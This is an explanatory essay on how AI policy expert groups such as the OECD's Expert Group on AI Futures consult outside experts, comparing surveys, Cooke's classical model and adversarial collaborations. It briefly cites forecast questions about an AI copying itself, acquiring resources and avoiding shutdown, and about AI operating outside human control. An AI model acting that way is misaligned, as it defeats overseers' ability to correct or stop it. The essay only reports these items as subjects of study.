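# Surveying Experts Outside a Core Group on AI Futures and Policy

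## Core expert groups on AI and why they consult outsiders

Governments planning for the future of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on expert judgment, because nobody has a settled method for working out how capable AI systems will be in ten years or which rules would make them safer. Ministries and international bodies therefore appoint people to advise them. A core group here means a small, named set of experts who meet regularly, comment on drafts and help the appointing body decide what to study. Outside experts are people with relevant knowledge who are not in the group. A core group can consult them in many ways, from long conversations with a handful of people to a questionnaire sent to thousands. These methods yield different kinds of answer, and time and money spent on one are not available for the others.

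### The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body with 38 member countries, launched one such group, the Expert Group on AI Futures, in July 2023. According to the OECD's concept note, the group is meant to prepare governments for developments that are still some way off. It covers milestones in advanced AI, the technology's medium- and long-term benefits and risks, and the policies that might steer them. Its remit includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could exceed human intelligence across a broad range of activities. The three co-chairs are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official.

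At the first meeting the OECD counted 54 experts from at least 21 countries, about a third of them women. The participants included senior researchers from Microsoft and Meta, civil servants from several governments, the philosopher Toby Ord and a policy analyst from the digital rights organisation Access Now. By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members.

OECD expert groups have no formal power. The OECD (2024) describes them in their terms of reference as advisory bodies of unpaid volunteers who may not issue guidance in the organisation's name. Their work feeds into an official OECD working party of national delegates. Each member country may nominate up to two experts per group. Business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community also nominate experts, and the co-chairs and OECD staff can invite more people to fill gaps. Appointments last a year and are renewable.

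The group normally meets by video for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. Meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it. This makes it easier for an employee of an AI company or a ministry to speak freely. It also means that the published summaries repeatedly attribute views to "some experts", and readers cannot tell whether that means three people or half the group.

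The group's size also limits discussion. If all 65 members spoke at an ordinary meeting with no presentations, each would have 83 seconds. Members can't easily bring outsiders into the discussion on their own, because the terms of reference forbid them to share the group's materials without authorisation. If the OECD wants outside experts to react to a draft, someone has to organise the consultation.

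"We don't claim to have all the answers," the co-chairs wrote in the OECD's launch announcement, which also acknowledged the AI field's poor record on diversity. They promised public consultations on draft reports and discussions that anyone could join.

### The June 2024 proposals and what came of them

On 25 June 2024 the group held its fifth meeting and discussed its plans for its second year. According to the OECD's record, one member suggested surveying experts outside the group about responsible scaling policies and AI risk thresholds. Under a responsible scaling policy, an AI company commits to particular precautions as its models become more capable. AI risk thresholds are levels of risk, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator has to respond, for instance by testing a system further or withholding it from release. The member especially wanted to hear from academia and civil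 society, on the grounds that the private sector already gives advice regularly.

Several others said that with 65 members, it was hard for everyone to contribute properly at a meeting, so the group should form sub-groups on particular topics. One added that these sub-groups could hold workshops with outside experts to gather more views and check the group's own thinking.

A survey on thresholds followed within three months. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in September and October 2024, and 166 took part, rating their agreement with up to 98 statements. The team, which included OECD staff, presented early results to the core group that November. The OECD's summary of that meeting (2025) does not trace the survey back to the June suggestion, so the connection is an inference from timing and subject.

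The survey also differed considerably from what the member had asked for. Of the 379 invitations, 268 went to the OECD's own network of AI experts and only 111 to researchers outside it. The Futures group belongs to that network, so some of those invited were presumably core group members. The November summary counts all 166 respondents as network members, which seems inconsistent with the invitation list. The later paper is more detailed and probably right. Of the respondents who gave their sector, just under half were from academia or civil society, and 22% were from the private sector.

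Twelve of the 13 question headings were about thresholds, and the other was about what mitigations would be adequate. Responsible scaling policies came up only indirectly, through statements about elements of these policies, such as whether a company should pause development when a model passes a certain capability level. The OECD does not appear to have separately surveyed outside experts on those policies.

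According to the OECD (2025), the core group began forming sub-groups in March 2025 on scenarios for AI capabilities and on "agentic" AI, which refers to systems that take actions with some independence. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a workshop on thresholds at the AI Action Summit, but OECD staff and the UK's AI Security Institute convened it, rather than a sub-group.

### Four purposes of outside consultation

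A core group might consult more experts to find considerations it has missed, improve its forecasts, map where experts disagree, or gain legitimacy so that outsiders have reason to accept the result, and there may be other reasons. The June suggestion rested on the idea that some kinds of people had not been heard enough. That is a good argument if the aim is to find missed considerations or gain legitimacy, but a much weaker one if the aim is better forecasts. The suggestion is close to bad advice if the aim is to map disagreement.

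When the aim is to find what the group has overlooked, a single reply can be enough. The OECD ran an open consultation on thresholds alongside the expert survey, and Schuett and colleagues report that one of the 45 participants raised the interactions among many AI agents, which may produce behaviour that developers could not easily predict while training each system in isolation. This may be the most useful answer in the consultation, although an opinion pollster would ignore it because only one person gave it.

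A core group should therefore ask a few open questions of people unlike its members and have an analyst read every reply. OECD staff take this approach on the *AI Futures* page, where they ask the public to suggest benefits and risks ten or more years away, including any "we may have not yet considered".

Fixed survey statements are a poor way to find objections to a survey's premise. The threshold survey did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool for governing AI, and the paper reporting it acknowledges that the questionnaire may have implied that they are. Some participants raised the doubt anyway, as did members of the core group when they saw the results.

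A forecast can be checked only if the question names a measurable outcome and a date, and the respondent gives a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' forecasts of how well language models would score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, with the actual result. Experts had given that result a 25% probability. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, had given it 7%. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Essays about whether progress would be "rapid" could not have established this.

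The OECD has tried this design too. At the June 2024 meeting, its foresight staff described what they called an experimental exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind to compare experts' probabilities with those from a crowd of superforecasters.

To map disagreement, an organiser has to ask enough people in each camp the same question in the same words. In the threshold survey, for example, respondents rated the statement that regulators or others should use the amount of computing power used in training to pick out AI systems for closer scrutiny. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), respondents from the private sector averaged −0.17 and everyone else averaged 0.79. A survey built mainly around academia and civil society, as suggested in June, could easily have missed that gap.

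The gap calls for some caution because, according to the paper, the sample was unbalanced between the private sector and the rest. The private-sector sample may also be very small. All five private-sector averages in the paper are, up to rounding, multiples of one twelfth, as any average of 12 whole-number answers would be. This suggests that the comparison is based on 12 or perhaps 24 company respondents.

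Disagreement matters to a core group because its own procedures tend to understate it. Under the OECD's terms of reference, co-chairs should aim for full consensus, but "rough consensus", meaning agreement by half the participants plus one, is enough. If the group doesn't reach even that, staff may neutrally report the lack of agreement. In November 2024, members asked for a clearer way to handle internal disputes and reflect them in publications. One expert proposed collecting everyone's opinion and showing the distribution of answers, without seeking consensus. A questionnaire can easily do this for both members and outside experts.

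Consulting outsiders can give a process legitimacy, which depends more on who had the chance to comment than on what they said. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* opened a month after the June meeting, with six broad questions, including how far thresholds based on computing power are appropriate and what requirements should apply to systems that exceed a threshold. Anyone willing to log in could comment, with no test of expertise, and the organisers extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October. They later published a list of participants and counted how many people had made each point, so contributors could see roughly what had happened to their comments.

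It is unclear how much legitimacy 45 participants can confer. The OECD advertised the consultation on its own blog, by email and on LinkedIn, which mostly reach people who already follow AI policy. At least three of the 45 had also answered the expert survey. Expert respondents only mildly favored public input into setting thresholds, rating it 0.66 on average on the same scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.43 for input from academic and research institutions.

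The purposes also conflict on small practical matters, such as whether to name participants. Anonymity helps people speak candidly about a dispute, and the expert survey was anonymous by default. A public consultation benefits from named responses. Forecasting organisers need at least a private record of who predicted what, so that they can identify the good forecasters.

### Breadth, depth and the routes to outside experts

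An elicitation is a structured procedure for getting people to state their judgments, often as numbers. Respondents have limited attention to give, and the designer has to divide it between breadth and depth. Breadth is the number and variety of respondents, and depth is how much time, reasoning and detail each respondent gives to each question.

The OECD has used both rating surveys and open questions in its work on AI futures. The threshold survey asked 166 people to rate 98 statements, with optional space for reasons. Later, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) put eight open questions to nine technical experts, such as what the best AI systems will still be unable to do reliably in 2030 and what evidence points either way. The core group then reviewed the OECD team's proposed scenarios.

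The acknowledgements list all nine as external experts, but two of the nine are insiders. Russell co-chairs the core group, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is on the participant list for its first meeting.

Several other methods fall between or outside these two designs. In an interview, the questioner can follow up on an answer and find out why someone holds a view. In a workshop, a few dozen people can respond directly to each other's arguments, but they may also defer to whoever is most senior. With a questionnaire, researchers can ask hundreds or thousands of people the same questions, though each person may spend only a few minutes answering. In a Delphi study, respondents answer anonymously over several rounds, see a summary of the others' answers between rounds, and may revise their own.

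A forecasting panel asks a standing group of people to update their probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of this kind, whose members revisited a question that the institute had first asked in the summer of 2025. An open public consultation has no invitation list. The OECD had held one before the thresholds project, for its *Report for public consultation* (2021) on classifying AI systems. In principle, any number of people can take part in such a consultation, but in practice participation depends on who hears about it and has time to respond.

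## The case for a few experts questioned in depth

Many questions about the future of AI mean little until somebody defines the terms, and a long rating survey gives people little chance to do that. In August 2023 the OECD began asking its core group to rate 131 possible benefits, risks and policy solutions from 0 to 10, once for importance and once for "actionability", for a total of 262 ratings per person. When members saw the early results, they asked staff to explain that a low actionability score meant only that something would be hard to do, because readers might mistake it for a low priority. Some also thought the survey was too long for a wider audience. These members had commented on the draft items, so outsiders who received the same form by email would presumably have understood it less well.

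Small differences in wording can also change the right answer. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one face and may have stars on three others. A reasonable answer is 1/6 if you ask how confident to be that a star will come up, because only one star is certain, but 4/6 if you ask whether a star could come up. Questions about whether AI "will" or "could" cause a disaster have the same problem, and the average answer is hard to interpret when people read the question differently.

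Giving participants more time on a question can also reverse a survey's finding. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked a group of people worried about AI to imagine that by 2030 AI systems had killed people in two separate events, the second worse than the first. Participants then estimated how likely AI would be to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. When they spent about ten minutes on the question, their answers made it one of the most alarming developments on the study's list. When they spent about an hour, the median answer was 17%, lower than the 25% they had started from before imagining any disaster. They still disagreed after the hour, with one person answering 90% and another 6%, and nobody knows which answer is closer to the truth.

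The case for questioning a few experts in depth is that hard questions need shared definitions, time to think and somebody to argue with, and a core group can provide these for only a few people. Delphi studies with small panels rest on similar reasoning. A small panel also makes it practical to test each expert's judgment before relying on it.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to do this is the classical model of structured expert judgment, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues developed in the late 1980s. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as treating experts as statistical hypotheses. Each expert's answers amount to a claim about the world that data can count against.

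Researchers first write the questions they want answered, which existing data can't answer. They then add test questions from the same field. The researchers know the answers to these or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. For every question, each expert typically gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The low and high values form a 90% range.

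The researchers then score calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For a perfectly calibrated expert, 5% of true answers should fall below the range, 45% between the low value and the median, 45% between the median and the high value, and 5% above the range. Call these expected shares $p_i$ and the shares that actually occur $s_i$. With $N$ test questions, the mismatch is

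$$D = 2N \sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, have a mismatch at least this large. Scores run from 0 (very bad) to 1 (good). Analysts calculate the score from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is a rough approximation when there are few questions. For example, a calibrated expert has about a nine in a million chance of giving 90% ranges that miss at least seven out of ten true answers.

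Calibration alone would reward people for giving uselessly wide ranges, so there is also an information score. The analyst sets a span of plausible values for each question and measures how tightly the expert has concentrated probability within it. If $w_i$ is the fraction of the span that each of the four intervals covers, and the analyst treats all values in the span as equally likely to begin with, the score for one question is

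$$I = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{w_i}$$

and the analyst averages this over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information. Anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets no weight at all, and the analyst normally picks the cutoff that gives the combined panel the best score. The panel's answer is then the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

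Suppose three experts answer ten test questions. Each centers their range in the plausible span and puts their median in the middle of that range.

| | Anna | Boris | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the span inside the 90% range | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/20 |
| True answers below the range | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between low value and median | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Between median and high value | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the range | 1 | 2 | 3 |
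| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.37 | 1.15 | 2.38 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.004 |
| Weight, with a cutoff that excludes Carla | 46% | 54% | 0% |

Anna is well calibrated, but her ranges are wide. Boris misses three answers out of ten, when a calibrated expert would miss one on average, but his ranges are so much narrower than Anna's that he gets slightly more weight. Carla gives the narrowest ranges and misses most of the answers. Suppose the researchers then ask how likely companies are to report more than 1,000 serious AI incidents in 2030, and Anna says 30%, Boris 10% and Carla 90%. The combined probability is 43% with equal weights and 19% with performance weights.

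### Performance weights against equal weights

The European Commission, the US Environmental Protection Agency and other government bodies have paid for studies of this kind. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 of them from 2006 to early 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of the 33. That is a weak result, because the researchers scored the panels on the same questions they had used to set the weights.

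It is fairer to set the weights using some test questions and score the panel on others. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, raised this problem and tried leaving out one question at a time in 14 older studies. Performance weights won in nine, but if each study were a coin flip, they would win at least nine about one time in five. Lin and Cheng later extended the exercise to 40 studies and found that performance weights did worse on new questions than on the ones used to set them. Eggstaff and colleagues got a result more favourable to performance weights. In 74% of some 75 million predictions on held-out questions, the true answer was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equal-weighted one.

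Colson and Cooke used 80% of each study's test questions to set performance weights, then scored performance weighting and equal weighting on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance with a probability of about 0.001. Its advantage came from its information score, which was about double that of equal weighting, while its calibration score was only about three quarters as high.

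How much that loss matters is debatable. Calibration scores vary so much that a fall of a quarter is small. In a typical study from this set, the best expert's score was about 890,000 times the worst expert's. But a fifth of 7 to 17 questions is only one to three, which is too few to expose overconfidence reliably, so the comparison may favour narrow ranges. Cooke also invented the method being tested. A government that mainly fears being surprised by an outcome outside the range has some reason to prefer equal weights.

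The case for testing experts is stronger than the case for any particular set of weights. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. An interviewer who trusts a few eminent people without testing them will probably include some who are not. The testing takes work, though, and Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding".

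### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In Cooke's method, experts answer separately, and the weighted average of their answers hides their disagreements. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together, often with a neutral moderator, to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The question about AI systems killing people came from an adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg and colleagues ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. It followed the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters failed to persuade each other about AI.

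Twenty-two people took part. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. The organisers expected them to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's position.

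Both groups' median probabilities barely moved. The skeptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring. The discussion itself may have caused very little of the change.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this. In a closing survey, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and the lists mostly matched what each side would have written for itself. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* spotted one gap. The skeptics' version of the concerned case left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics argued that many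 things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Each side treated the outcome it expected as the default and asked the other to justify a long chain of unlikely steps.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift their forecasts for 2100. From about 250 ideas, the organisers selected 33 for quick forecasts and then four for longer ones. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The two sides also trusted different people. Hearing that alignment researchers (who work on making AI systems do what people intend) had changed their minds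 would matter a lot to the concerned group and not at all to the median skeptic.

Timing accounted for more of the dispute. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically useful mental work by 2100. Their estimates of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years were also fairly similar, at 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450.

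A one-line survey question would have recorded only the medians, 0.1% and 25%, and a minister might well have concluded that the skeptics saw nothing to worry about. But one skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." That comment may be more useful than either median to a core group deciding whether a disagreement should affect policy.

Questioning experts in depth did not remove every ambiguity in the wording. A LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to defer to AI advisers that served their interests. If participants interpreted the question differently, that would explain some of that 405-year gap.

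### The Oxford Process

At the OECD group's second meeting, in September 2023, some members wanted to explore their disagreements further and suggested following the "Oxford Process". The OECD describes this as a method in which scholars debate a controversy until they agree on a fair description of where they disagree. It would suit a core group well because members would not have to reach a common view, and readers would get a more useful account of the disagreement than one that refers only to "some experts".

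The OECD's notes link to a document that describes something rather different. *The Oxford Process on International Law Protections in Cyberspace* (Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict, 2022) collects papers from a project that brings international lawyers together to clarify which cyberattacks the law forbids. The lawyers hold a workshop on a specific problem, look for emerging consensus, and publish it as a short statement for others to sign. More than a hundred lawyers have signed each of the five statements. The institute says the emphasis is "on unity, not on differences".

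At the first workshop, in May 2020, for example, participants agreed that international law prohibits states from carrying out cyber operations that seriously harm essential medical services in other countries. They disagreed about why, with some relying on sovereignty and others on human rights or the laws of war. The resulting statement set out what they agreed on without committing them to one legal basis. A separate workshop report covered the disagreements.

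This could still be useful for AI policy. People who disagree about whether the main danger is misuse or loss of control might agree that developers should report serious incidents. But a core group that published only the consensus statement would leave out the map of disagreement that the OECD members asked for.

They may have been thinking of another Oxford project, the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford Martin Restatements*, though this is a guess. These reviews of the scientific evidence on contested policy topics aim for neutral language, reflect the breadth of scientific opinion and draw on wide consultation. The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, uses them as a case study in transparency and argues that policymakers need to know about fundamental disagreements within a project team. OECD staff responded to the suggestion by promising to send members drafts of future publications,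 so that everyone could check that they described debates fairly. This procedure is less demanding than either Oxford project because members comment separately and don't have to settle on shared wording with people they disagree with.

### Objections and replies

Whoever picks a small panel strongly influences its conclusions. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people for holding views far apart, so the two groups' medians don't show how common either view is among experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, also recommended some of the concerned participants. The organisers were studying a dispute, so they needed capable people on both sides rather than a representative sample, but this means a core group shouldn't quote such numbers as "what experts think". Performance weights help only partly, because they can reduce a badly chosen expert's influence but can't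 add the views of someone who wasn't invited. Letting each camp nominate its own representatives would be an improvement, provided the core group already knows what the camps are.

The difficulty of writing test questions is, to my mind, a more serious problem for Cooke's model than for the other methods.

Analysts can test experts on next year's benchmark scores or data-centre electricity use, but skill at those questions may not carry over to questions about the world in 2100 or the effects of a treaty nobody has signed. Colson and Cooke note that even in ordinary engineering studies, researchers rarely get to observe the quantities they wanted to know. The held-out comparisons therefore show that success on some test questions predicts success on others. Analysts have to assume that it also predicts success on the questions they care about, and for AI that assumption looks weak. Experts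 and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about near-term developments but disagreed about extinction, so near-term questions might not show which group to trust about the long run.

A defender of the model can answer that many policy decisions depend on the next few years, for which good test questions exist, and that a test of overconfidence is better than no test. Both points seem right. They support using performance weights for forecasts to about 2030 and structured argument without weights for anything much later. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves write that there is no evidence that anyone can make good forecasts of technological change over many decades.

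The remaining objection is that long discussion changes few minds, though evidence from other fields is a little more encouraging. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in the behavioural sciences, for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Nearly all said they would do it again. However, nobody from an abandoned project replied, and no scholar said that the results had favoured the other side.

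Opponents in those projects could also usually run an experiment together and look at the data. The AI participants mostly had each other's arguments, and arguments about 2100 give people little reason to abandon a considered view. Two months of discussion probably won't make outside experts converge, but a core group can learn a good deal from it about why they differ. Participants spent roughly 1,200 hours in total, estimated by multiplying each group's median hours by its 11 members. That is enough time for 2,400 people to spend half an hour each on a questionnaire.

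## The case for one questionnaire sent to many experts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Few of these researchers will ever sit on a core group, and most don't know anyone who does. A wide survey can therefore bring in points that nobody in the group would have raised. It also lets a government see how opinion is spread across a field, so that it doesn't mistake the views of a few prominent people for everyone's.

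### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose a share $p$ of experts would raise a particular point, such as a risk missing from the core group's draft, if somebody asked them an open question. One expert picked at random fails to raise it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ experts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one of them raises it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 2% of experts would raise the point, a group of 65, the size of the OECD's core group in 2024, has about a 73% chance of hearing it. With 300 people the chance is 99.8%. The advantage of numbers is larger for rarer points:

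| People answering an open question | Point that 2% would raise | Point that 0.5% would raise |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17% | 4% |
| 39 | 55% | 18% |
| 65 | 73% | 28% |
| 188 | 98% | 61% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 78% |

If a share $p$ of experts would raise a point, a survey needs about $3/p$ answers for a 95% chance of hearing it at least once. That means 150 answers for a point that 2% would raise and 600 for one that 0.5% would. In the OECD's consultation on thresholds, only one of the 45 participants, about 2.2%, raised interactions among AI agents. If that is the true share, another consultation of the same size would miss the point more than a third of the time.

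The formula assumes that respondents are drawn independently from the field, which is rarely true. Colleagues read the same papers, and organisers often find new respondents by asking existing ones for names. In an extreme case, 300 respondents might form 60 groups of five, with everyone in a group giving the same answers. The survey would then cover only as much as 60 independent experts would, about 70%, which is slightly less than 65 would cover.

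It also assumes an open-ended question, because people can't add a missing risk by ticking a box, however many of them receive the form. Even with a text box, $p$ depends on how hard people think. Someone in an hour-long conversation will probably mention more than someone typing a line at the end of a questionnaire. If the questionnaire cuts $p$ from 2% to 0.5%, 300 replies have a 78% chance of including the point, which is only slightly better than 65 conversations.

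Experts in different specialisms may also raise different points. Suppose only people in one specialism would raise a particular point, that this specialism makes up a tenth of the field, and that a fifth of its members would mention the point. That is 2% of the whole field, but 30 replies from the specialism would give a 99.9% chance of hearing the point, about the same as 300 replies from the field at large. A core group that suspects where its blind spot lies would do better to survey that specialism, and to use the wide survey when it doesn't know where to look.

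### Reaching people the core group does not know

The United Nations has tried this for a core group of its own, the High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations. In May 2024, the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, a survey for the body. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), gives the results from 348 experts in 68 countries.

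The organisers first invited people from their own networks and the group's. During the 13 days of the survey, they kept inviting people through referrals and regional contacts, especially from regions that discussions of AI often neglect. Half the respondents still came from the UN's "Western European and Others" group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia. The other half included 67 people from Africa and 63 from Asia and the Pacific.

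Respondents rated their concern about 14 kinds of harm over the following 18 months. 71% were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread. They worried most about damage to the integrity of information (78%) and states' use of AI in armed conflict (75%). Fewer than half were that concerned about AI systems acting autonomously in ways nobody intended, or about unintended interactions among several systems. Most also expected technical change in AI (74%) and its adoption (89%) to speed up.

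The differences between groups of respondents are more useful to a core group than the overall ranking. Women were more concerned than men about all 14 harms. On human rights violations, they averaged 4.12 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.49 for men. African respondents had the highest overall concern of any region. Experts outside the Western group were more worried than those in it about unintended autonomous actions (3.28 against 2.95), which is evidence against the idea that loss of control mainly worries people in rich countries. Some of these comparisons rest on few people, and only 13 respondents came from Eastern Europe. The organisers balanced men and women within the regional halves, so regional differences alone don't explain the gender gap.

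One open question asked which people or groups AI might harm. Only 188 respondents gave a meaningful answer, so the coverage formula should use 188, which is still ample for catching a point that 2% of experts would raise. The global South came up in 46 answers and marginalised communities in 43. The published chart of answers leaves out every group that only one person mentioned. A group that 0.5% of experts would name has a 61% chance of coming up at least once among 188 answers, but only a 24% chance of coming up at least twice. The omission makes the chart tidier but removes much of what a core group would want from an open question. An annex listing the single mentions would have taken a page or two.

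A survey can also reach a profession that seldom appears in research on AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report on 111 national security practitioners, out of 350 invited by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Of the 111, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who worked on the survey, said at its launch that her institute had found this group very hard to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

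These respondents had a longer questionnaire than most, with over 70 questions that the organisers expected to take 30 to 50 minutes. The organisers offered them $150. When asked for the three gravest AI threats to US security, 72% included deliberate misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. 96% said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Most expected AGI-like systems by 2032.

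They agreed much less about losing control of AI. The median probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. A core group that invited two or three of these people to a meeting could have formed almost any impression of the risk. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable.

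Even the organisers' press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreports the median. It states that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability respondents gave for that event. Half of them gave a probability of 33% or less, and the median does not directly show how many expected it to happen.

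### Seeing how opinion is spread

With thousands of respondents, researchers can ask many questions without exhausting anyone. Grace and colleagues gave each person a random selection of questions. Each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do four of 39 tasks, which ranged from folding laundry to writing a hit song, and this produced around 250 estimates per task. The researchers could also word the same question differently for different people. A core group of 65 is too small for this to work well.

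For dates, each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, for example the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, with $F_i(t)$ the probability that person $i$ gives to the milestone by year $t$. They then averaged the curves:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

The headline date is the year when the averaged curve, $F(t)$, reaches 50%. Averaging the curves keeps confident outliers in the result, whereas the median respondent's date would depend little on how extreme those outliers are. By this method, the 2023 respondents gave unaided machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047.

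Respondents were hard to sort into optimists and pessimists on whether this would be good for humanity. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The median probability given to such outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%, with one in ten respondents giving at least 25%. Nearly two thirds put some probability on both extremely good and extremely bad results. A core group would misjudge the field if it knew only the median, which leaves out how worried that tenth is, or if it had met only people from that tenth.

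A survey can show where the views of prominent voices differ from those of the wider field. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. A minister who had followed the two widely signed open letters on AI safety that attracted a lot of publicity in 2023 might have wrongly guessed that researchers wanted the technology to slow down. But 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, so a minister who had heard only from the letters' critics would have been wrong too.

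Yoshua Bengio was one of nine technical experts on the OECD's panel, so his views made up a ninth of its evidence. He was also one of the survey's 2,778 respondents, and among those who agreed to be thanked by name. Giving his answers the same small weight as everyone else's is right for finding out what the field thinks, though not necessarily what is true, since some experts have thought about a question far longer than others.

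A core group can also publish the field's opinions alongside its own. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, did this in its 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, led by Francesca Rossi. The panel's members wrote chapters on 17 topics and surveyed the wider research community on them. Among the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Such figures let readers check whether many researchers share a chapter's views. A survey with more respondents from AI companies might have given a different result.

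How experts' answers are spread can matter more than their average. In spring 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, asked foreign policy experts how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Respondents moved a slider from two or three actors at one end to dozens at the other. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, with 46% on the side of fewer actors and 54% on the side of more. An average would have fallen close to the middle, although only 10% of respondents were near the midpoint.

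The near-even split is more informative than the narrow majority. Even in a random sample of 362, 54% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the result could easily come from an evenly divided profession. The sample also wasn't random, because CFR had written to its own individual and corporate members and to a network of partner institutes. Of the respondents who gave a location, 84% were in North America.

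The majority looks even less secure when the responses are split by age. Among respondents aged 65 or over, who made up 41% of those who gave their age, 32% expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. About 57% of the two younger groups combined expected concentration, which reverses the headline result. "Experts disagree sharply, partly by age" would therefore be a better summary for a minister than "experts lean towards diffusion".

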